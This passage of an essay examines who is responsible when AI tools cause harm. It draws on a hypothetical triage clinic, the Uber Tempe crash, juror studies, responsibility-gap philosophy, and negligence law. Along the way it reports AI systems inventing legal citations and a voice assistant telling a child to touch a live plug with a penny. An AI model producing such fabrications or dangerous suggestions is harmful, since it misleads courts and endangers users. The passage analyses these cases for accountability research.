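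The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. These findings do not assign blame, but prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. A county attorney from outside the area reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter written eight months before the NTSB's report, the attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019).

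Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. A civil jury can divide fault, as one did between Tesla and a distracted driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, but this criminal case had only one defendant.

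Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death, so she was not only a scapegoat. The case still fits Elish's idea, because the criminal blame fell only on her even though Uber had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so it did not escape all consequences. Its conduct may have fallen short of a crime, but the letter does not explain why.

### How observers divide the blame

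In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to judge hypothetical cases in which a car controlled jointly by a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that the public might therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

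Franklin, Awad and Lagnado seemed to find the opposite in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021). In two studies, participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes, whether the situation was harder for a machine or for a person. But these studies compared an automated car with a separate human-driven car, whereas the earlier experiments divided blame within one car. People may hold a self-driving car to a high standard when it drives alone and still put more blame on a human who shares control of it. The shared-control experiments are the better guide to a case like Tempe or the clinic.

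Mock jurors also seem to punish supervisors for disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, a radiology AI company, reports the percentages of participants who held the radiologist liable:

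| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

This difference is partly reasonable. A warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again, and an abnormality that the AI also misses may be hard to see. But the value of a warning depends on how often the AI's warnings are false. When participants learned that half of them were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Anyone judging a supervisor who ignored a warning should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate first.

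How the radiologist worked mattered too. In a 2026 follow-up, which Penn State says used the same hypothetical case, the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist still missed it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked twice. A second look may be good evidence of care, but it takes time that the clinic's nurse does not have.

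Such judgments could worsen automation bias. A nurse who expects more blame for wrongly overruling the tool than for wrongly agreeing with it has a reason to agree, even if the clinic formally gives him full authority. The results may not apply everywhere, however. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that the American experiments tested lay jurors, while in some legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability.

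### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Lawyers who file citations invented by an AI usually have much less excuse than Vasquez or the nurse. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It grew from 712 cases in late December 2025 (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Bloomberg Government, 2025) to 2,334 in November 2026 (*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert, 2026).

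Only some of the 2,334 cases involve lawyers, and fewer led to a professional sanction. In October, when the database was slightly smaller, the legal data company Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American cases. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, and only 116 of the lawyers' cases were marked as having led to a professional sanction. People without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case or even that AI systems invent them, so they often don't meet the competence condition. A lawyer has the training, the duty to check and the authority to delete a citation before signing the document. The citation also gives the lawyer enough information to look up the case and see whether it exists.

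Lawyers have also had plenty of warning since 2023, when a New York court found in *Mata v. Avianca* that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Buying a specialist product does not remove the duty. In a 2026 case that Vaquill AI describes, a lawyer used a research tool from an established legal publisher, and the appeals court said the risk of errors remained.

Time is the condition most open to dispute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility anyway. A lawyer who receives a document late has less time to check it but can still refuse to sign it. The third lawyer's honesty may also have helped him, since several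 courts have said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers before them had been open about their mistakes.

Some lawyers have tried to blame their subordinates. One in Colorado discovered the invented cases before a hearing, did not tell the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. The disciplinary judge suspended him. He had deliberately tried to make the intern a moral crumple zone, but failed because the court looked at who had the duty to check.

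The number of cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools. If that is right, lawyers may not have become more careful. They may even find the remaining errors harder to catch, since the research on complacency suggests people watch a reliable system less closely.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

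The EU's AI Act turns some of the five conditions into legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that supervisors can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

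These duties fall on companies rather than on the individual supervisor. They cover information, competence and authority fairly directly. The articles set no minimum time per check, so a nurse with 20 seconds per patient would have to argue that the clinic had not given him the necessary "support". They also do not specifically require anyone to tell him how his past decisions turned out.

None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the earlier date could apply to the clinic's tool if the clinic were in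 the EU. If the tool counts as a medical device, the later date might apply instead.

### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that such policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. If the nurse's signature had not made the tool look safe, the clinic's manager might have rejected it for sometimes sending heart attack patients home. The signature also lets people blame the nurse when the tool fails.

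This is a good reason to distrust a signature as proof of safety, but without the nurse, the tool would make the same errors and nobody would be there to catch even the obvious ones. Green proposes making institutions justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. The clinic could gather such evidence by secretly adding test cases with wrong ratings to the nurse's queue, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If the nurse caught only 4 of 20 wrong ratings, the clinic would learn that its safeguard was weak before a patient got hurt.

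People can also do part of the supervising in advance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose this for AI agents that take too many steps for anyone to approve each one. The person in charge sets rules for what the agent may do and when it must hand over to a human, then inspects the results and revises the rules. They accept that this could create its own illusion of control, since a rule can miss a danger nobody thought of. But the clinic's managers, with far more than 20 seconds to think, could have made a rule that no patient with nausea and upper back pain goes home without an examination. That rule would have protected this woman however long the queue was.

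## Deciding whether anyone is morally to blame

Suppose the records confirm that the clinic's manager chose quick mode in January, after two nurses had left. Nobody meant to harm the patient, and nobody could have predicted that the tool would underrate her in particular.

Some philosophers think it may be wrong to blame anyone in a case like this, because a machine that learns its own behaviour seems to leave the people around it with too little control and knowledge.

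### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias set out this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting with ordinary products. A manufacturer hands control of a product to its operator by explaining in the instructions what the product will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles normally don't explode.

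Learning machines do not fit this arrangement. In one of the paper's examples, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator changed its own settings after installation, in response to the building's traffic. Such a system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes.

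The argument has five steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot control or predict some of what it does.
3. So they do not deserve blame for those actions.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it does not deserve blame either.
5. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

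Matthias never states step 4, but the conclusion depends on it, and most philosophers accept it. Matthias also holds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. The gap will therefore keep growing unless people find a way to deal with it in moral practice and the law.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered a weapon that kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and they do not control which targets it chooses. The commander sent it into battle but did not pick these victims, and the more independent the weapon is, the less its choices depend on the commander's orders. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concludes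 that using these weapons would be wrong.

In 2016 John Danaher described a related problem, the "retribution gap". People who suffer a serious wrong usually want somebody to be punished, but when a robot caused the harm there may be nobody who deserves it. Because they still want punishment, they may look for a scapegoat, who at the clinic would probably be the nurse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) also mention the danger of scapegoating in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

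### Four gaps at the clinic

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four problems, each of which could arise at the clinic:

| Gap | What is missing | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | The manager, the engineers and the nurse each have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons and actions | The nurse cannot say why the rating made sense, because he does not know what it was based on |
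| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | If the clinic belongs to an NHS trust, the trust cannot explain a triage policy that depends on a private company's settings |
| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers care about speed and accuracy, and regard understaffed clinics as somebody else's problem |

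The gaps need different remedies. Software that explains each rating might help the nurse, but it would not make the engineers think about staffing. The argument from control and foresight is only about culpability.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that AI created the culpability gap. They see it as a new form of the older problem of many hands, to which AI adds opacity and unpredictability. They still think the gap matters, because people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, and their victims are less likely to get compensation.

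*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The names suggest a distinction investigators can use. If nobody can find out who switched on quick mode, the problem is a lack of knowledge, and better records would solve it. If the nurse has to answer for the ratings but only the manager can change the mode, the nurse lacks the necessary control even if the records are perfect.

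### Blame for a risk whose details nobody could predict

One reply to the argument is that step 2 demands too much foresight. A drunk driver does not know whether he will hit anyone, but he knows that drunk driving kills people, and he deserves blame for driving anyway. Similarly, the clinic's manager could have known that a rushed nurse would catch fewer of the heart attacks the tool missed.

A kind of harm can be foreseeable even when the particular event sounds bizarre. Kiener mentions in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Hardly anyone would have predicted that instruction, but a company whose product talks to children can foresee that the product might suggest something dangerous.

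Heavy use makes harm of a given kind easier to foresee. If a triage tool underrates 4% of heart attacks, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it will underrate at least one of the next 100 is:

1 − 0.96^100 ≈ 98%

The developer can therefore be almost certain that the tool will fail somebody.

Matthias anticipates this point in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most elevators perform does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible. That is fair if the question is who made this elevator ignore the 34th floor. But one can also ask who chose to sell an elevator with that error rate, and the seller needed exactly this kind of statistic to make that choice responsibly.

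Matthias concedes a good deal elsewhere in the paper. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly describing its dangers. In another example, software looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist, and its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias argues that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if the system's limits are known in advance, because society has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. But that decision is a human choice about risk, and people can ask whether it was a good one.

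Step 2 is also most convincing for a machine that, like the elevator, keeps learning after it is sold. The clinic's tool was a fixed version, so an expert could rerun it. Its developer could have run the same version on thousands of past cases before selling it.

However, the manager is not to blame just for knowing about a risk, any more than surgeons are to blame just for knowing that some of their patients will die. The manager deserves blame only if taking the risk was unreasonable, given its benefits, the available precautions and the people who would bear it. So this reply does not show that someone is always to blame, but it does let the investigator ask a better question, which is whether the risk was reasonable. Test results and staffing records can help answer that, whereas nobody could have predicted the individual error.

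### Control through command

Johannes Himmelreich disputed the other half of step 2 in 2019. A commander decides whether to send autonomous weapons, and so has some control over whether they cause harm, contrary to an assumption in the case against them. Himmelreich defends the more general idea that people can be responsible because they are in command. For example, a hospital director deserves blame for knowingly appointing an untrained surgeon, even though the director doesn't perform the operations.

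The clinic's manager had this kind of control and could have stopped using the tool at any time. If head office had bought the tool and locked its settings, the manager would have had much less control, and the investigator would have to look at people higher in the organization.

The comparison with human subordinates does not help assign blame for harm that an AI system causes under a careful commander. If a soldier commits a crime against such a commander's orders, people blame the soldier, but if an AI system takes the soldier's place, there is nobody to take that blame. Commanders are culpable only if they used their command badly, for example by giving poor instructions or ignoring warnings.

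### Existing practices of blame

Daniel Tigard argues that AI creates no responsibility gap, because people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with it. The patient can demand an explanation. The clinic can insist that the developer fix the tool, and the clinic's owners can take away the manager's power to change the tool's settings. None of them has to prove that somebody could have predicted the rating.

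*Responsibility gaps and technology* points out that whether this answers the argument depends on an older dispute about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. On one view, these attitudes and the practices around them determine who is responsible, so a society can close the gap by adjusting its practices. On the other, responsibility depends on facts about a person's control and knowledge, so resenting someone who had neither is a mistake, however common. Matthias takes the second view and calls it an injustice to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control.

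When a car and its human driver both make mistakes, people tend to blame the car less. This is another reason not to rely on existing practices alone, since even practices flexible enough to identify a culprit can lead people to blame the wrong one.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs puts the burden of proof on those who worry about such gaps, asking them to specify when gaps occur and explain why anyone should be concerned about them. Specifying when they occur is harder than it sounds. If unpredictability were enough, a gap would open whenever a new drug had an unexpected side effect, and few people describe such cases as responsibility gaps.

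Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. For AI, they require that the technology reduce the overall risk and keep the risk to each person as low as is technologically feasible. If it does both, the remaining accidents are nobody's fault and pose no moral problem.

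Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it should prove. Engineers broadly agree on what careful bridge-building involves, but the care an AI developer should take is the point in dispute. The objection is good, but the gap it describes looks temporary. As testing standards for triage tools develop, it will become easier to say whether a developer met them.

Feasibility also depends on whose choices are being judged. The best triage tool anyone can build may still miss more heart attacks than a nurse working without one. Its developer might have done everything possible, but the clinic could have avoided the extra risk by not using the tool.

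### Assessing the people at the clinic

Together, these replies suggest four questions to ask about each person. Could they have foreseen this kind of harm? Could they have reduced the risk? Was it unreasonable not to? If so, do they have an excuse?

The manager is culpable unless there is an excuse, such as a salesperson's assurance that quick mode was just as safe. The manual required full mode, the manager knew that two of the four nurses had left, and cutting the number of appointments would have reduced the risk at some cost in income. The manager would be culpable even if nobody had been hurt yet. Another manager who made the same choice but never had a patient with a heart attack on a busy day would deserve the same blame for taking the risk, although that manager would have no injured patient to answer to.

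The developer's managers are to blame if they hid quick mode's higher error rate from the clinic. They have a much better defence if the manual warned of this on its first page, although one could still ask why they offered the mode at all. The nurse deserves some blame if he knowingly signed for checks he had not made. The receptionist deserves no blame, because she typed in what the patient told her.

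So this version of the case has no responsibility gap, even though nobody predicted the rating and nobody can read the model's workings. The manager was at fault for the choice of mode and the staffing, and understood both.

### When everyone took due care

Suppose instead that the developer tested the tool on thousands of records of women and men and published the error rates, which were lower than those of nurses working alone. The clinic used full mode and had enough staff. The nurse spent four minutes on the record, asked the patient two more questions and found nothing alarming, because the patient's symptoms were unusual. The rating was among the 1% that are still wrong in full mode.

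None of the replies identifies a culprit here. Blame requires fault, and no one involved was at fault. They knew about the risk, but it was reasonable to take it, and the manager, who was in command, led well.

This is a responsibility gap only if it also meets the second half of the definition, that someone seemingly ought to be responsible. A patient harmed by a well-tested drug may be angry and still accept that nobody did anything wrong. If the clinic's patient would see her case the same way, she has suffered an accident. She may find that harder to accept if the error was one no human would make, such as a low rating caused by a misspelled word. But a strange error is also a reason to recheck whether the developer's tests were good enough.

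In other cases, many small faults combine to cause harm. Suppose twenty people each skipped a minor check, and no single omission would have mattered. Each deserves a little blame, which seems too little for a permanently damaged heart. Part of the answer may be that whoever organised the work failed to make anyone responsible for the whole, which is a larger fault than any of the twenty.

Cases in which no one is to blame may be rare. The Minab strike, the intrusion into Hugging Face and the crash in Tempe are not clear examples, because in each case people had missed earlier warnings or removed protections. But these cases attracted attention partly because so much went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often harm occurs despite due care.

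### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers propose that people could volunteer to take the blame when no one is at fault. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of holding the post. But blame implies a fault, so accepting it in advance cannot make a commander blameworthy if they did nothing wrong. If they did do something wrong, they are blameworthy whether or not they agreed to be.

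Kiener (2025) avoids this problem by defending a version in which people take on answerability. Taking responsibility would create a new duty, much as a promise does. An engineer who had made no mistake could tell the patient that she had worked on the tool and would answer for it. The engineer would then owe the patient an explanation if the patient demanded one. Only people who helped build or use the system could meaningfully take responsibility in this way. If a stranger offered to answer for the tool, the patient might reasonably feel insulted.

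Nobody has to volunteer to take responsibility for an AI error, and a company's lawyers may well advise against it. The clinic or the developer could make answering for errors part of a particular job, but it might give that job to someone junior with no power over the product. That person would then be a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they didn't control. Public statements of responsibility are also easy to make, though the patient can test one by asking for the records.

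Trystan Goetze's idea of "moral entanglement", published in 2022, gives people a reason to take responsibility for harm. Parents often apologise for damage their child did, even if they supervised the child properly, because the child's actions are bound up with their own lives. Goetze thinks computing professionals can be entangled with the systems they build in a comparable way, and should take responsibility for the harm these systems cause.

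The comparison to a parent works better for a small team than for a large company. An engineer who spent six weeks on the tool's date format is little like a parent to it. Conscientious employees might also feel responsible for the harm while the executives who set the deadlines do not.

### Strict answerability

Kiener also argues that people can owe an answer whether or not they volunteer. On this account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. The account is "strict" because the person need not be at fault. Unlike strict liability in law, it requires an explanation, which may include an apology, rather than payment or punishment.

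In the main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Every driver has an obligation to guard against collisions, so he owes the child's parents an answer. He can say briefly that he was careful but failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. He would wrong the family a second time if he walked away and called it bad luck.

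To explain why, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason persists when someone fails to act on it. If a father cannot take his children to the beach today, his reason for going becomes a reason to go tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's reasons for protecting the child become reasons to answer to her parents. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but accepts that it is not conclusive proof.

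Applied to AI, the account makes many people responsible. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, has designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both fully answerable, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. The size of a person's contribution can affect how strong their duty to answer is, but not whether they have one.

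The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and that an action does so only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If the harm was unforeseeable, they had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues, who apply strict answerability to AI agents, use Kiener's reply that the opportunity can come earlier, when a person can still take precautions against that type of harm. The triage tool's developer could not respond to the error in this patient's rating but could test the tool in advance for heart attacks rated too low.

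The reply works for the clinic, but people can't take precautions against a type of harm that nobody has thought of. Strict answerability therefore still requires some foresight, though much less than blame does.

Baum and colleagues also specify who may demand an answer. In their example, an AI agent handles a research leader's mail and repeatedly declines a student's requests for supervision. The student can demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasons. The research leader can justify what happened, excuse it, deny that the agent caused the harm, or argue that her role did not require her to prevent it. If she can do none of these, she owes an acknowledgement or an apology.

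All this changes the subject, because the original argument was about blame, and it will not satisfy anyone who wants to see somebody punished. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is a separate question too. But the patient may find an explanation more useful than a culprit, especially when there is no culprit to be found.

If a dozen people and companies are all fully answerable, each can refer her to the next. The clinic could prevent this by acting as her single point of contact and collecting the others' answers for her.

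### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are a good thing. In a tragic choice, every option seriously wrongs somebody. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients may feel guilty for years, whichever patient gets the bed. Letting a machine choose could relieve the doctor of that burden.

But people still have to decide to use the machine and choose its criteria. They would be making the tragic choice earlier, in a meeting, without seeing the patients. The family of the patient who died would still want to know the reasons. Managers might also be tempted to describe ordinary cost-cutting as a tragic choice. And the argument does not apply to the clinic's patient, because her low rating was a plain mistake that did not save anybody else.

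### A mathematical proof that accountability can fail

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to show that under certain conditions no assignment of responsibility can be acceptable. Their "Accountability Incompleteness Theorem" is about groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. In the clinic, the nurse and the tool would form such a loop if the tool continually adjusted its ratings to the nurse's corrections while he adjusted his corrections to the tool.

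The theorem measures an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying the share of its actions that its supervisor would not approve by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. If these shares are 0.8 and 0.9, the agent's autonomy is 0.72.

An acceptable assignment of responsibility has to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
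- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is larger than some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The proof considers outcomes that only the members of the loop can affect, so that only they can bear responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that none of the *n* members can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, where *A* is the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop. The rest is arithmetic:

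Largest possible total = n × (1 − A)

Completeness requires a total of 1, so the axioms conflict whenever A > 1 − 1/n

For the clinic's loop, the limit is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. At an autonomy of 0.72, the nurse and the tool can each bear at most 28% of the responsibility, which leaves 44% with nobody.

Some systems stay below the limit. In the paper's hospital example, two AI models and a physician form a loop with an autonomy of 0.175, well below the limit of 0.667. A group of trading agents comes close at 0.621, and raising its autonomy to 0.70 leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. The theorem does not apply if people review an AI's output and nothing flows back to the AI. The researchers also simulated 3,000 random groups, which behaved as predicted, but they note that this tests only their model's consistency, not how well it describes real systems.

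### Whether the axioms assume the conclusion

The conflict comes mainly from the foreseeability bound and completeness, which clash by themselves even in a case without any AI. A man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger. He can foresee the victim's death with a probability of one in six, so the bound limits his responsibility to about 17%. Completeness requires somebody to bear the other 83%, but there is nobody else to bear it, and almost everyone would call him fully responsible.

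The bound is wrong because it treats the probability of a harm as a maximum share of responsibility. Probability matters to blame, because a higher risk usually makes an act more reckless. But luck does not reduce the blame of a man who takes a serious risk for no good reason. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable assignment always exists below the limit. That requires the probabilities with which the participants can foresee the outcome to add up to at least 1, and in the revolver case they do not.

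Completeness is doubtful too, since it rules out blameless accidents. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Under the axiom, this would be a failure of accountability. The axiom also treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among people, a view that Kiener rejects, as do Baum and colleagues. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, and might disappear if coalitions could bear responsibility together.

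The formula's link between autonomy and foresight is a separate problem. A system can have a known error rate even if nobody can predict its individual errors, just as people can foresee heads with a probability of one half without being able to predict a given toss of a fair coin. Yet the formula implies that nobody can foresee the outcome at all when an agent is fully autonomous, because 1 − 1 = 0.

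The theorem is also too permissive in one respect, because it allows responsibility to be assigned to AI agents. In the hospital loop, the physician's share can be at most 1 − 0.175, or 82.5%, and the remainder is assigned to the two models. If a machine cannot be responsible, there is a gap of at least 17.5% in an example that the paper classes as safe.

For these reasons, the theorem does not prove that blame becomes impossible once AI agents are autonomous enough. Considering loops is still useful, because when people and a system keep adapting to each other, it is harder to foresee what they will do together. A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by collecting the nurses' corrections, training a new version on them and testing that version before any clinic uses it. If the new version underrates heart attacks, there will be a signed test report and a signed release decision.

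## Proving that a developer, deployer or user was negligent

Negligence, like moral blame, depends on whether someone took an unreasonable risk. But the clinic's patient has to prove duty, breach, causation, foreseeability and damage in court, separately against each defendant. Nobody disputes the damage to her heart. The other four elements depend to very different degrees on whether anyone can explain the tool's rating.

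If the clinic is in England, her lawyer will probably start with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026. The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the features the taskforce has in mind: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning and limited user control. The statement's main conclusion is that existing English law can deal with most AI harms. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply to AI failures, and often no practical difficulty either.

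The statement does not bind any court. English judges have adopted earlier taskforce statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes, so this one may well influence them. But the taskforce acknowledges, in a passage that the Law Gazette quotes, that courts do not appear to have applied negligence law to AI failures yet, so its conclusions are predictions.

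### Who owed the patient a duty of care

The clinic and the nurse clearly owed the patient a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes a patient this duty whether they read the scan with AI or with the naked eye. The receptionist, as the user, has a narrower duty to take reasonable care to enter what the patient tells her.

The developer has no contract with the patient and never meets her. The taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application may still owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the application's output was likely to contain errors, that professionals would struggle to detect them and that they would cause harm. The triage tool fits this description well because its screen shows the nurse a rating without the readings it is based on.

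A developer that has already issued safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty, which could discourage developers from fixing faults. A&O Shearman doubts that this incentive matters much. Withholding a fix makes harm more likely and could itself be a breach if a court finds a duty anyway.

If the triage company built its tool on another firm's general-purpose model, a claim against that firm would probably fail at this point. Such a model has so many possible uses that the patient would struggle to show that the firm should have foreseen this one. She would have a better argument if the firm had advertised its model to clinics.

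### Proving carelessness

Breach is about what people did, so an opaque model does little to hide it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests looking for audit logs, test documentation and model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and known limits. In the clinic's case, the evidence might include the following:

| Type of evidence | Against the developer | Against the clinic | Against the nurse or receptionist |
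|---|---|---|---|
| Industry standards | Its competitors test separately for heart attacks in women, and it did not | Professional guidance tells clinics to try a tool on past cases first | Most nurses would look at the patient before signing |
| Test results | It knew quick mode missed more heart attacks and did not tell customers | It never asked for the results | The nurse had seen a list of cases that the tool often gets wrong |
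| Ignored warnings | Other clinics had complained about low ratings | The nurse had told the manager in writing that he could not keep up | The nurse closed a message telling him to check the patient's record |
| Misuse of instructions | Its sales staff recommended a mode that its own manual ruled out | The manager chose quick mode although the manual required full mode | The receptionist skipped a question on the form |

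Following common practice helps a defendant but does not always protect it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) points out that American courts have found the customs of whole industries inadequate. English courts judge professionals by what a reasonable body of their profession would have done, and A&O Shearman expects that standard to change as AI develops.

American courts also have a rough formula for reasonable care, from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

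cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose that 50 of the clinic's patients each year are having heart attacks. Quick mode underrates 4% of them and full mode 1%, and the hurried nurse catches one in three of the errors. If each remaining error does £200,000 worth of harm, and full mode would cost the clinic £60,000 a year in lost appointments, then:

Extra patients sent home = 50 × (0.04 − 0.01) × 2/3 = 1 a year

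Expected harm = 1 × £200,000 = £200,000 a year

By this measure, the manager was careless. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and any monetary value placed on a damaged heart is disputable. But the figures would come from tests, patient records and accounts, so the calculation doesn't require knowing why the tool rated any particular patient as it did.

With the most powerful general-purpose models, a lawyer may also be able to find out whose job it was to act on a warning. Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice covers the management of systemic risks, meaning large-scale ones. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four responsibilities that developers have to allocate:

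- **Risk oversight:** supervising how the company manages these risks, typically at board level.
- **Risk ownership:** managing the risks themselves.
- **Risk support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking on their work.
- **Risk assurance:** giving the board an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate.

Developers have to describe this allocation in their safety frameworks, and Measure 8.2 requires them to give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a risk owner read a warning and did nothing, the company can hardly argue that the warning was nobody's responsibility.

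However, the Code is voluntary, and breaching it would not automatically be negligence. Measure 8.1 also would not cover the triage tool, because underestimating the urgency of one heart attack is not a systemic risk. But the Commission's report notes that the measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, and an expert witness could cite that practice against a smaller developer.

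### Negligence by not using AI

The taskforce also thinks that a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. Its examples, as reported by Mills & Reeve, include a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to check a very large number of similar transactions for fraud.

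The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, responding to the taskforce's draft in *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), calls the radiologist example overly simple. It thinks failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent, because a tool becomes the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines and medical colleges recommend it. On this view, a clinic that went back to unaided nurses after the patient's heart attack would face little risk of liability for doing so until such recommendations existed.

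### Proving that the carelessness made a difference

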